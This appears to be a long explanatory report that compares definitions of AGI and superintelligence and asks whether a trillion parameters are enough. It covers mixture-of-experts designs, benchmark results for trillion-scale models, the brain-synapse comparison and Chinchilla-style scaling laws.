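| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
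| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None (this would be ASI) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system must match the median literate, fluent English speaker, which is harder than matching the median person worldwide. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may be far better at some and worse at a few. The top level is close to Musk's definition of digital superintelligence, except that Musk's covers "anything" rather than most tasks.

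The scale is useful for comparing other people's definitions. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared that the leading chatbots were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place their definition at level 1, Legg's at level 2 and the one in OpenAI's charter at level 4. So two people could agree about what a chatbot can do, but one could call it AGI while the other thought it was three levels short.

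One criticism is that the scale has five grades of performance but only two of generality. A system competent at 60% of cognitive tasks and one competent at 95% would both count as Competent AGI, although the second could replace people in many more jobs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel made this objection and proposed five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

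### Ten abilities and a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They assess this by adapting the tests psychologists give to people, which are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. It developed from a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. One standard list has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues set aside six physical or sensory ones and based their own ten abilities on the rest.

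Each ability is worth 10%, and an AGI would score 100%. The 10% for reasoning, for instance, consists of 2% for deduction, 4% for induction, 2% for working out what other people know, 1% for planning and 1% for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the system must infer an unstated rule for sorting cards after being told only whether each attempt was right. GPT-5 scored 7% for reasoning, losing 2% on induction and 1% on adaptation.

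| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

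The most striking result is that both models scored zero on storing memories. Neither could do typical tasks, such as recalling the user's grocery list from an earlier conversation, to any useful degree. Both also scored zero on the part of memory retrieval that tests whether a model avoids making things up.

GPT-5 scored 3% out of a possible 10% for speed, all of it for reading, writing and doing arithmetic quickly. It got nothing on the other seven speed tests, which include reaction times and moving a pointer, partly because it was slow with images and sound. Full marks for speed would have raised its total from 57% to 64%, so by this measure, making GPT-5 fast enough to respond in real time would still have left it far from AGI.

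A system with full marks in every ability except memory storage, where it scored zero, would get a total of 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the separate scores as well. The total also depends on the choice to add the scores, since multiplying them would give GPT-5 zero. And because each ability counts for at most 10%, the test can't measure superhuman performance. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved important new theorems would not score any higher in mathematics.

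*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks but not a fixed set of questions, and people grade the answers by judgement, so different graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the approach with taking its list of abilities from a theory that AI companies can't revise. It objects that whoever designs the test still chooses the weights, the conditions for testing memory and the way scores are combined. It also finds the definition unclear about whether a system that does well only when prompted qualifies.

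No official update seems to have replaced the October 2025 scores, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses them. The scores are therefore poor evidence about the best models of late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues thought at the time a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind think existing tests are too narrow and don't compare AI systems with people well enough. Their framework also has ten faculties, but a different list, which includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and correcting one's own thinking). They propose giving the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people a system beats in each faculty.

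They don't say which profile would count as AGI. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, they would want further checks before concluding much, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. They recommend measuring speed separately in each faculty, since it depends partly on hardware.

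The framework, published in March 2026, is mostly a plan for tests that did not yet exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. People rely on all five at work, and without good tests it's hard to be confident that a model has or lacks them.

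### Learning as the standard

In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks that tests of skill don't measure this. As Fletcher and Khan summarise his objection, a developer can get a high score with enough training data or by optimising for the task, without producing a system that copes well with anything new.

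For example, suppose a person learns a new card game in an hour and a program reaches the same standard after ten million practice games. A test of skill would score them equally, but Chollet would call the person far more intelligent, assuming they started with similar knowledge. Pei Wang, with a similar emphasis, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources.

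Judging a system by how few examples it needs to learn suits cases where the future will differ from the training data, but as a definition of AGI it can give strange results. A model that could do almost every job better than people might not qualify because it had needed too many examples, though its employers would care very little about that until the jobs changed.

### Has AGI arrived?

People have claimed since at least 2023 that AGI is here. That year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cited the range of topics, tasks and languages that chatbots could handle as evidence. Musk claimed in a 2024 filing in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. A year later he gave his own much newer Grok 5 only a 10 per cent chance of reaching human-level intelligence. Unless he thought GPT-4 was better than Grok 5 would be, he was using two different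 standards. Fletcher and Khan also cite Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who has compared Claude's coding to that of the company's best engineers and speculated that some models have reached a kind of AGI.

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that current models already qualify as AGI. One good reason to take this view seriously is that we regard people as generally intelligent even though nobody is competent in every field, and most adults can't write a program or read more than a few languages. If we require a machine to have no serious weaknesses, we are holding it to a standard that no person meets.

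Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but argue that it must come with adequate performance. A model that attempts every kind of mathematics and often gets it wrong is general only in a weak sense. They were writing about the models of 2023, and mathematics is no longer the best example. Fletcher and Khan argue that benchmarks mostly test performance in "closed worlds", where someone has specified the problem in advance, whereas people show their intelligence most clearly when goals conflict and information is missing. On their view, matching people at coding is evidence of a specialised skill.

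The comparison with human weaknesses also favours the models less than it seems to. A person who doesn't know Mandarin can usually learn it and retain what she learns, but GPT-5's zero for memory storage reflects a missing ability to learn, not just a missing skill. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) makes a related point about metacognition, that people may finish a long task more reliably than a machine that is better at each step, because they notice their mistakes and recover from them.

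GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, renewed the argument. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper, declined to call Astra AGI despite its very high score. This is consistent with Chollet's definition, because a single test covers only some of the new situations a system might have to learn in. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, also disputed that Astra was AGI.

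Marcus's standard, set out years earlier, is an intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. In 2022 he proposed five tasks to test for it: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. At least the last now looks within reach, since Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The cooking task requires a robot, so a language model would fail it however well it reasoned. Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out physical skills.

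Some researchers reject the concept of AGI. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans aren't general intelligences because their abilities cover only the tasks that matter to them, which are a small part of all possible tasks, so "human-level" and "general" can't mean the same thing. In 2026 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors also argued that the concept is mistaken and proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in its place.

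The point about humans seems right, but it barely weakens the definitions above. Legg, Morris, Hendrycks and their colleagues all say they mean something close to the human range, and researchers can test for that even if the name is poor. The criticism is stronger as advice about what to build. If breadth across human tasks isn't especially valuable, developers might do better to aim for systems that quickly become excellent at whatever people need.

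### Facts and words

One way to sort these disagreements is to ask which would remain if both sides knew and accepted every test result. Those that remain are disagreements about what words mean.

Much of the dispute would remain, because the two sides could still disagree about whether to compare a system with the median adult, skilled adults or the best adults, whether "most" tasks are enough, and whether skill counts or only the ability to acquire it. More experiments wouldn't settle these questions, although people can have good reasons for preferring one answer, such as wanting to know when jobs are at risk.

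Other disagreements are about facts and would disappear if the facts were known. These include whether a model that does well on benchmarks also does well on messy work that nobody has specified in advance, and how much practice it needs to learn an unfamiliar task. Fletcher and Khan expect a large gap between performance on tests and on open-ended work. Someone who thinks that current models are AGI may expect a small gap, and would then disagree with them about what would happen if a company gave a model a real project.

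A model might save notes to a file after each conversation and read them before the next. A test can show whether it then recalls a grocery list from an earlier conversation, but whether the notes count as the model's memory is partly a choice of definition. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long inputs and search tools as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it. Part of the disagreement can be tested, because Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that long inputs will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

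*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends settling on a definition of AGI before judging whether a system meets it. This would at least prevent people from choosing a definition after seeing the results. A company that wants to announce AGI, for example, should say before testing its system what would count as failing.

### Why superintelligence need not wait for AGI

An AI system's abilities don't all rise together, as GPT-5's scores show. Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged". People often assume that a system will first become as capable as a person in general and later become superhuman, but that would be a reasonable expectation only if its abilities rose together.

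On the scale of Morris and colleagues, an ASI is by definition also an AGI, because a system that beats everyone at most tasks also beats the median skilled adult at them. But individual abilities can become superhuman much earlier. AlphaFold, for example, is a narrow system at the scale's top performance level. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

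The definition of AGI affects how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence might be. A system might beat every human in eight of ten abilities but fall below the human median in memory and planning. If the definition requires at least median performance in all ten, the system becomes an AGI only when its developers raise those two abilities to the median. It then needs to improve only those two to become superhuman in all ten. That step could be short, or very long if memory and planning turn out to be hard to improve. Either way, the system's abilities never resemble those of an ordinary person.

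Superintelligence, if defined more narrowly, can also arrive before AGI. Suleyman's medical superintelligence could exist without AGI, and so could a system that is superhuman only at designing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI that can do all of AI research and development by itself "Recursive AI". They say that it could lead to superintelligence and that it may arrive before or after AGI. Such a system might not need good hearing or eyesight, which account for 10 of the 43 percentage points that GPT-5 was missing.

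## What a trillion parameters are, and what models of that size can do

None of the definitions above requires a particular number of parameters, but the claim specifies a trillion. The significance of that number depends on the model's design, because two models of that size can differ thirtyfold in how many parameters they use for each token.

### Counting the parameters

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, for example to work out which noun "it" refers to. The feed-forward step processes each token's list separately.

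Both steps multiply the list by grids of numbers, and the entries in those grids are nearly all of the model's parameters. If the width is d, attention uses four grids of size d × d. Three of them help determine which earlier tokens matter and what to take from each, and the fourth combines the results. The feed-forward step usually expands the list to four times its width with one grid and shrinks it back with another, which takes 8d² parameters. A layer therefore has about 4d² + 8d² = 12d² parameters, and a model with L layers has about

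12 × L × d²

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Each layer has about 12 times the square of the width in parameters, or 1.8 billion, so the 96 layers together have about 174 billion. OpenAI gives the total as 175 billion. Most of the difference comes from a table that stores a starting list of 12,288 numbers for each of about 50,000 possible tokens.

A developer could reach a trillion parameters with the same design by using 128 layers and a width of about 25,500. That is a third more layers than GPT-3 and about twice the width, which is enough because doubling the width quadruples the parameter count. Such a model would be dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Few developers have built very large dense models. Google's PaLM, from 2022, is among the largest dense language models with a published size, at 540 billion parameters. The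 trillion-parameter models whose designs are public use a different approach, called a mixture of experts.

### Mixture of experts

For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter it uses. A dense trillion-parameter model would therefore need about two trillion operations per token. A mixture of experts needs far fewer because it leaves most of its parameters idle at any moment. In most layers, it replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, the experts, and adds a small component called a router. When a token arrives at one of these layers:

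1. The router multiplies the token's list by a small grid of its own, which gives a score for each expert.
2. The router picks the few experts with the highest scores. The others do nothing for this token.
3. Each chosen expert processes the list as an ordinary feed-forward block would.
4. The layer adds up the experts' outputs, with more weight on those that scored higher, and passes the result on.

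The next layer's router chooses again from its own set of experts, and the next token may take a different path. Training adjusts the routers along with the rest of the model. A router can easily start to favor a few experts, which then receive more training and are chosen even more often, so developers add a correction that spreads the tokens more evenly. Despite the name, nobody assigns the experts subjects such as chemistry or law, and it is often hard to describe how the work is divided among them.

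One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, meaning that the model uses them for a single token. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 896 experts, from which the router chooses 16 for each token, and two shared experts that process every token.

Each token therefore uses one in 56 selectable experts but about one in 27 parameters, because the attention grids and the shared experts work on every token. If the selectable experts are all the same size, these figures imply that every token uses the same 55 billion or so parameters. The other 2,745 billion belong to the selectable experts, and each token uses about 49 billion of those.

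The idle parameters let the model store information it rarely uses, so it can use different experts for a sentence about Hungarian grammar and a line of code. They still have to stay in memory, however, because the model might use any of them for the next token. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, the compressed format that SemiAnalysis lists for it.

"A trillion parameters" describes how much a model stores, but it describes how much work the model does per token only if the model is dense. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2*, that earlier Moonshot model has one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 32 billion parameters, or about a thirtieth as much as a dense model with a trillion. Sparse models of the same total size also differ in how many parameters are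 active. Ling-1T, from Ant Group's inclusionAI team, has a trillion parameters too, but about 50 billion are active.

Nobody who makes the claim specifies a dense model, and the slogans behind it come from companies that build or serve sparse ones. If the claim is nonetheless meant to cover only dense models, it remains untested, because no developer seems to have released one with a trillion parameters.

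### The first trillion-parameter models

Models of this size are older than ChatGPT. In January 2021, Google researchers published the Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion parameters and up to 2,048 experts in a layer, with each token going to just one. It learned by filling in missing stretches of text, and the researchers then had to train it further for each kind of task. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, it gave exactly the right answer 87.7% of the time, while another Switch model a quarter of its size did so 89.6% of the time. The smaller model did about ten times as much computation for each token, which may explain its higher score.

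Five months later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. It could write poems and produce pictures from descriptions, and the academy claimed leading results on nine benchmarks, though outsiders had little chance to check them. No one has shown that either model could work through a long problem, use software tools or reliably follow instructions for an unfamiliar task, all of which much smaller models can now do.

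### Models near or above a trillion

The table lists the main models of about this size since mid-2025. Most have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and count them. Grok 4.5 is an exception, and the size given is Musk's own figure, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

The scores come from two organisations that test models independently. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the first GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The Intelligence Index, from the company Artificial Analysis, averages nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The last column uses version 5.0.1 of this index, with scores from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models. A dash means only that the table gives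 no score.

| Model | Released | Total | Active | Who gave the size | ECI | Intelligence Index 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T | 32B | Developer | 141 | — |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | About 1T | Not disclosed | Developer | 144 | — |
| Ling-1T | October 2025 | 1T | About 50B | Developer | — | — |
| Ring-1T (a reasoning version of Ling-1T) | October 2025 | 1T | About 50B | Developer | — | — |
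| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1T | 32B | Developer | 146 | — |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1T | 32B | Developer | 148 | — |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 1T | 32B | Developer | 151 | — |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | Developer | 150 | — |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 1.5T | Not disclosed | Musk, on X | — | — |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | Developer | — | — |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody | — | — |
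| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 1T | 42B | Developer | — | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | By November 2026 | 2.4T | 95B | Developer | — | — |
| Mistral Large 4 | By November 2026 | 1.1T | 52B | Developer | — | 26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | By November 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | Developer | — | 46 |

The ECI scores are from a single edition of the index, except for Kimi K2's, which is from a later edition and may not be exactly comparable with the others.

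Intelligence Index scores are comparable only within one version. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 points in April 2026, but the same April model has 45 in the company's later comparison, *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*, because the company had changed the tests. The index changed again in October, when, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped four tests, added three and switched to a harder set of physics problems. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 61 for Grok 4.6, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that score is from August, before the October change, so it cannot be compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46.

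OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing from the table because they don't publish the sizes of their leading models. OpenAI's last flagship with a published parameter count was GPT-3. Some reports say recent models have around ten trillion parameters, but none of the three companies has confirmed such a figure. If the reports are right, the best systems of 2026 have well over a trillion parameters, and their remaining limitations would be further evidence that a trillion is not enough for superintelligence.

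### What these models do well and badly

Epoch AI's *Kimi K2 (Jul 2025)* ranks the model 123rd of 247 as of late November 2026, with 141 points against 173 for the best. It ranked 10th of 126 when it came out. Its results vary widely by task. It ties for the best score on a creative writing test and isn't far behind the leaders at forecasting events. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of practical command-line tasks, it scores 28%, compared with 85% for the best model. On GSO, a software engineering test, it scores 5%, compared with 88% for the best.

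inclusionAI has made one of the few direct claims about what a trillion parameters do. Its model card for Ling-1T has a heading about "emergent intelligence at trillion-scale". As evidence, it reports that the model called software tools correctly about 70% of the time on one benchmark after only light training in following instructions. An ability is emergent only if smaller models lack it, however, and the card gives no result for a smaller model with the same training. Further down, the card lists tool use among the model's weaknesses, along with long-term memory, conversations of many turns and occasional confusion about its own role.

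Another weakness of DeepSeek V4 Pro is that when it lacks the answer to a factual question, it gives one anyway 94% of the time, according to tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran in April. The smaller V4 Flash does so 96% of the time. Extra parameters may help a model answer more factual questions correctly, but here they did very little to stop it from answering when it lacked the facts.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the table on the November version of the Intelligence Index, scores 46 out of 100. The index doesn't mark a human level, so the score isn't a percentage of human ability. Some of the tasks are hard even for specialists, such as business projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. But a system that did everything better than any human would presumably score much higher on office work and programming.

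### Equal sizes and unequal abilities

If a trillion parameters gave a model a fixed level of ability, models of that size should score about the same, and smaller ones should score lower. The pairs below test both predictions. The scores in each pair come from the same version or edition of the same index. The last row uses the Progress Index, a combined estimate of general capability from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*.

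| Index | Model | Score | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1T, November 2025 | 146 | Kimi K2.6, 1T, April 2026 | 151 |
| ECI | Qwen3-Max, about 1T, September 2025 | 144 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 235B, July 2025 | 145 |
| ECI | GPT-4, size not disclosed, June 2023 | 122 | Gemma 3, 27B, March 2025 | 131 |
| Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | Mistral Large 4, 1.1T | 26 | Tencent Hy4, 774B | 35 |
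| Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 1T | 30 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 552B | 33 |
| Progress Index 1 | Qwen3.8 2.4T | 318 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 180B | 320 |

The Kimi K2 series comes closest to a controlled experiment, since one company changed the training while keeping both the total and the active size fixed. From K2 to K2.6, the score rose by about ten points in nine months, nearly as much as OpenAI's models gained on the same index between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which came out almost two years apart. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Moonshot's announcement of K2 Thinking mentioned only post-training, the stage after pretraining, and saw this as part of a wider trend of gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 38% more training computation than K2 Thinking, so it probably also benefited from more pretraining.

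Some of these gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI's likely range for K2 Thinking is 143 to 152, which overlaps with 149 to 158 for K2.6. The two Qwen pairs are best read as ties, which is still enough to refute the second prediction. The bigger Qwen3.8 model has 13 times as many parameters as the smaller one and uses about 16 times as many for each token, but its score is not measurably higher.

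The comparison between GPT-4 and Gemma 3 is clearer because the ranges don't overlap. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, but an unconfirmed report puts it at about 1.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about nine times as much computation to train as Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model that Google released less than two years later. Likewise, Epoch AI describes GPT-4.5 as the largest of OpenAI's GPT models, but GPT-4.5 scores 138, eight points below GPT-5 mini, a small model released six months later.

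Benchmarks may overstate what small models can do, though, because developers can train them to do well on the kinds of questions that tests ask. In August 2026, Willison (2026) called Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" for scoring 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point behind an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro about sixty times its size. On the newer tests of version 5.0.1, the same model scores 20, below both Mistral Large 4 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. This isn't a direct retest, because neither of those is the model it nearly matched in August, but it suggests that the near-tie made the small model look better than it was.

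The August result is also less surprising given how many parameters each model uses at a time. The Qwen model is dense, so it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion, so it does less than twice as much work per token.

Size does matter. The largest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also scores highest on both of Artificial Analysis' indices, and leads the next model by 11 points on the Intelligence Index. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, beat Kimi K2.6 on release, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it did so with 21% fewer output tokens. But Qwen3.8 2.4T is nearly as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro and scores about the same as models a quarter of its own size. The most natural explanation is that extra parameters let a model learn more, and training determines how much it does learn. Someone who knows only that a model has a trillion parameters could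 guess that it was expensive to build and came out after 2020, but not how well it performs.

### The comparison with the brain

A trillion sounds impressive partly because people compare parameters with synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, though estimates vary severalfold.

Companies have used the comparison in marketing. In August 2021, the chip maker Cerebras advertised "brain-scale" AI, meaning hardware for models with up to 120 trillion parameters. That month its chief executive told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion, and the number circulated widely until Sam Altman dismissed it. Geoffrey Hinton used the comparison to make nearly the opposite point in a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He observed that language models have at most about a hundredth as many connections as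 a brain, yet GPT-4 knows far more than any one person, and suggested that the models' learning algorithm might be better than ours.

Taken at face value, this comparison counts against the claim, as the one using Bostrom's higher estimate did. A trillion parameters would be 1% of a brain, and the 32 billion that Kimi K2 uses for each token would be about 0.03%.

There are good reasons not to equate a parameter with a synapse. A parameter is one number that normally stays fixed while the model is in use, whereas a synapse changes as the brain works, over periods from milliseconds to years. A synapse's effect also depends on the timing of signals and on where it sits on the nerve cell. The cell itself does a lot of processing too. When David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a single cell from the cortex in 2021, they needed networks five to eight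 layers deep. On that evidence, one synapse could be worth many parameters.

Brains and language models also learn from very different amounts of experience. inclusionAI trained Ling-1T on more than 20 trillion tokens. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 170,000 years to read that much text. Since the brain has far more connections than a language model and far less experience to learn from, there is no reason to expect the two to need the same number of connections for the same ability. Much of the brain also handles tasks that a language model never has to do, such as keeping the body upright.

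The number of synapses is not a good measure of ability even among humans. Small children have many more synapses in the cortex than adults, and lose many of them as they grow up and become more capable.

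## How size, data and compute lower prediction error

Adding parameters fairly reliably improves how well a language model predicts text. Researchers can estimate the improvement before they build the model, so they can work out roughly how much a trillion parameters should improve prediction.

### Measuring the error

A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and rises as p falls. Cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, is the average loss per token over a long text that the model did not see in training.

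Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens that come next in a text. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that average, here 2.15. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, for an average loss of 0.44 and a perplexity of 1.55.

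No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because what people have already written doesn't fully determine what they write next. A sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" has several good continuations, and even an ideal predictor would have to divide probability among them. Nobody knows exactly how much of the loss on real text is unavoidable.

### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell smoothly as transformers grew. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as the model had enough data and training time. More data and more compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) had similar effects, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

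The practical advice that followed was to use extra compute mainly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fits this pattern, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Two years later, DeepMind researchers concluded that models like GPT-3 were much too large for the amount of text they had learned from. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

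L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra error from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the extra error from training it on too little text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs. A tenfold increase in N always divides A/N^α by the same factor, so each successive tenfold increase removes less error than the one before. The same is true of D and B/D^β.

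Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model must therefore use less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the lowest loss comes from increasing parameters and tokens at about the same rate, which works out to around 20 tokens per parameter.

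DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters and took about as much compute, but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The 2020 results differed largely because of how the earlier team had scheduled its training runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Since then, few people have treated the number of parameters as a goal in itself.

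Developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained for longer may cost more to train to a given loss, but it costs less each time somebody uses it. For a popular chatbot, this saving soon exceeds the extra training cost.

### What ten times the parameters would buy

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published for their formula were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), at Epoch AI, recovered the data from a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They noticed that the original fit implied far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's own advice. Their corrected version is

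L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Here is what it gives for two dense models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| | 100 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Error from limited size | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Error from limited data | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| **Loss** | **1.921** | **1.881** |
| Perplexity | 6.83 | 6.56 |
| Training compute (operations) | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |

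Increasing the parameters and compute tenfold lowers the loss by 0.04 and the perplexity by about 4%. The gain is this small even though, with these constants, a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens are almost exactly the best use of that much compute. Keeping 100 billion parameters and training on ten times as much text would have lowered the loss by only 0.018.

A drop of 0.04 may be significant. If the estimate of the floor is right, the smaller model had only 0.104 of avoidable error, and the larger one removed nearly 40% of it. The formula doesn't show how much this improves the model's abilities. It also predicts no abrupt change at a trillion parameters or any other size, only a curve that steadily flattens as models grow. With 15 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only another 0.03.

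These figures should be read with considerable caution, because the largest model behind the fit had about 16 billion parameters and none was trained on more than about 500 billion tokens. The example therefore extends the curve about 60-fold in size and 30-fold in data. Genewein and colleagues observe that scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down. The constants also apply to one mixture of text and one training method, so the third decimal place means little, and the general shape of the curve is more reliable than the specific numbers.

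### Sparse models

The formula is for dense models, but the trillion-parameter models with public designs are mixtures of experts, and it isn't obvious whether N should be their total or active parameter count. For Kimi K2, the size term is 0.032 using the total of a trillion parameters and 0.107 using the 32 billion active ones. The latter is larger than the term for the 100-billion-parameter model in the table.

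A sparse model's effective size seems to lie between its active and total parameter counts. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that for a fixed training budget, models with more total parameters and a smaller share of them active reached a lower loss. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian and colleagues, the Ant Group team behind Ling-1T, trained more than 300 models. One with about 17 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters using about a seventh of the compute. The idle parameters helped a lot, but the sparse model only performed like a dense one about a third of its total size.

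Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) shows how the benefit of adding experts tapers off. Using one in 48 experts for each token instead of one in 8 reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.69, a useful but modest saving for roughly six times as many experts. All these experiments used models far smaller than a trillion parameters, so applying the results at that size again requires extrapolation.

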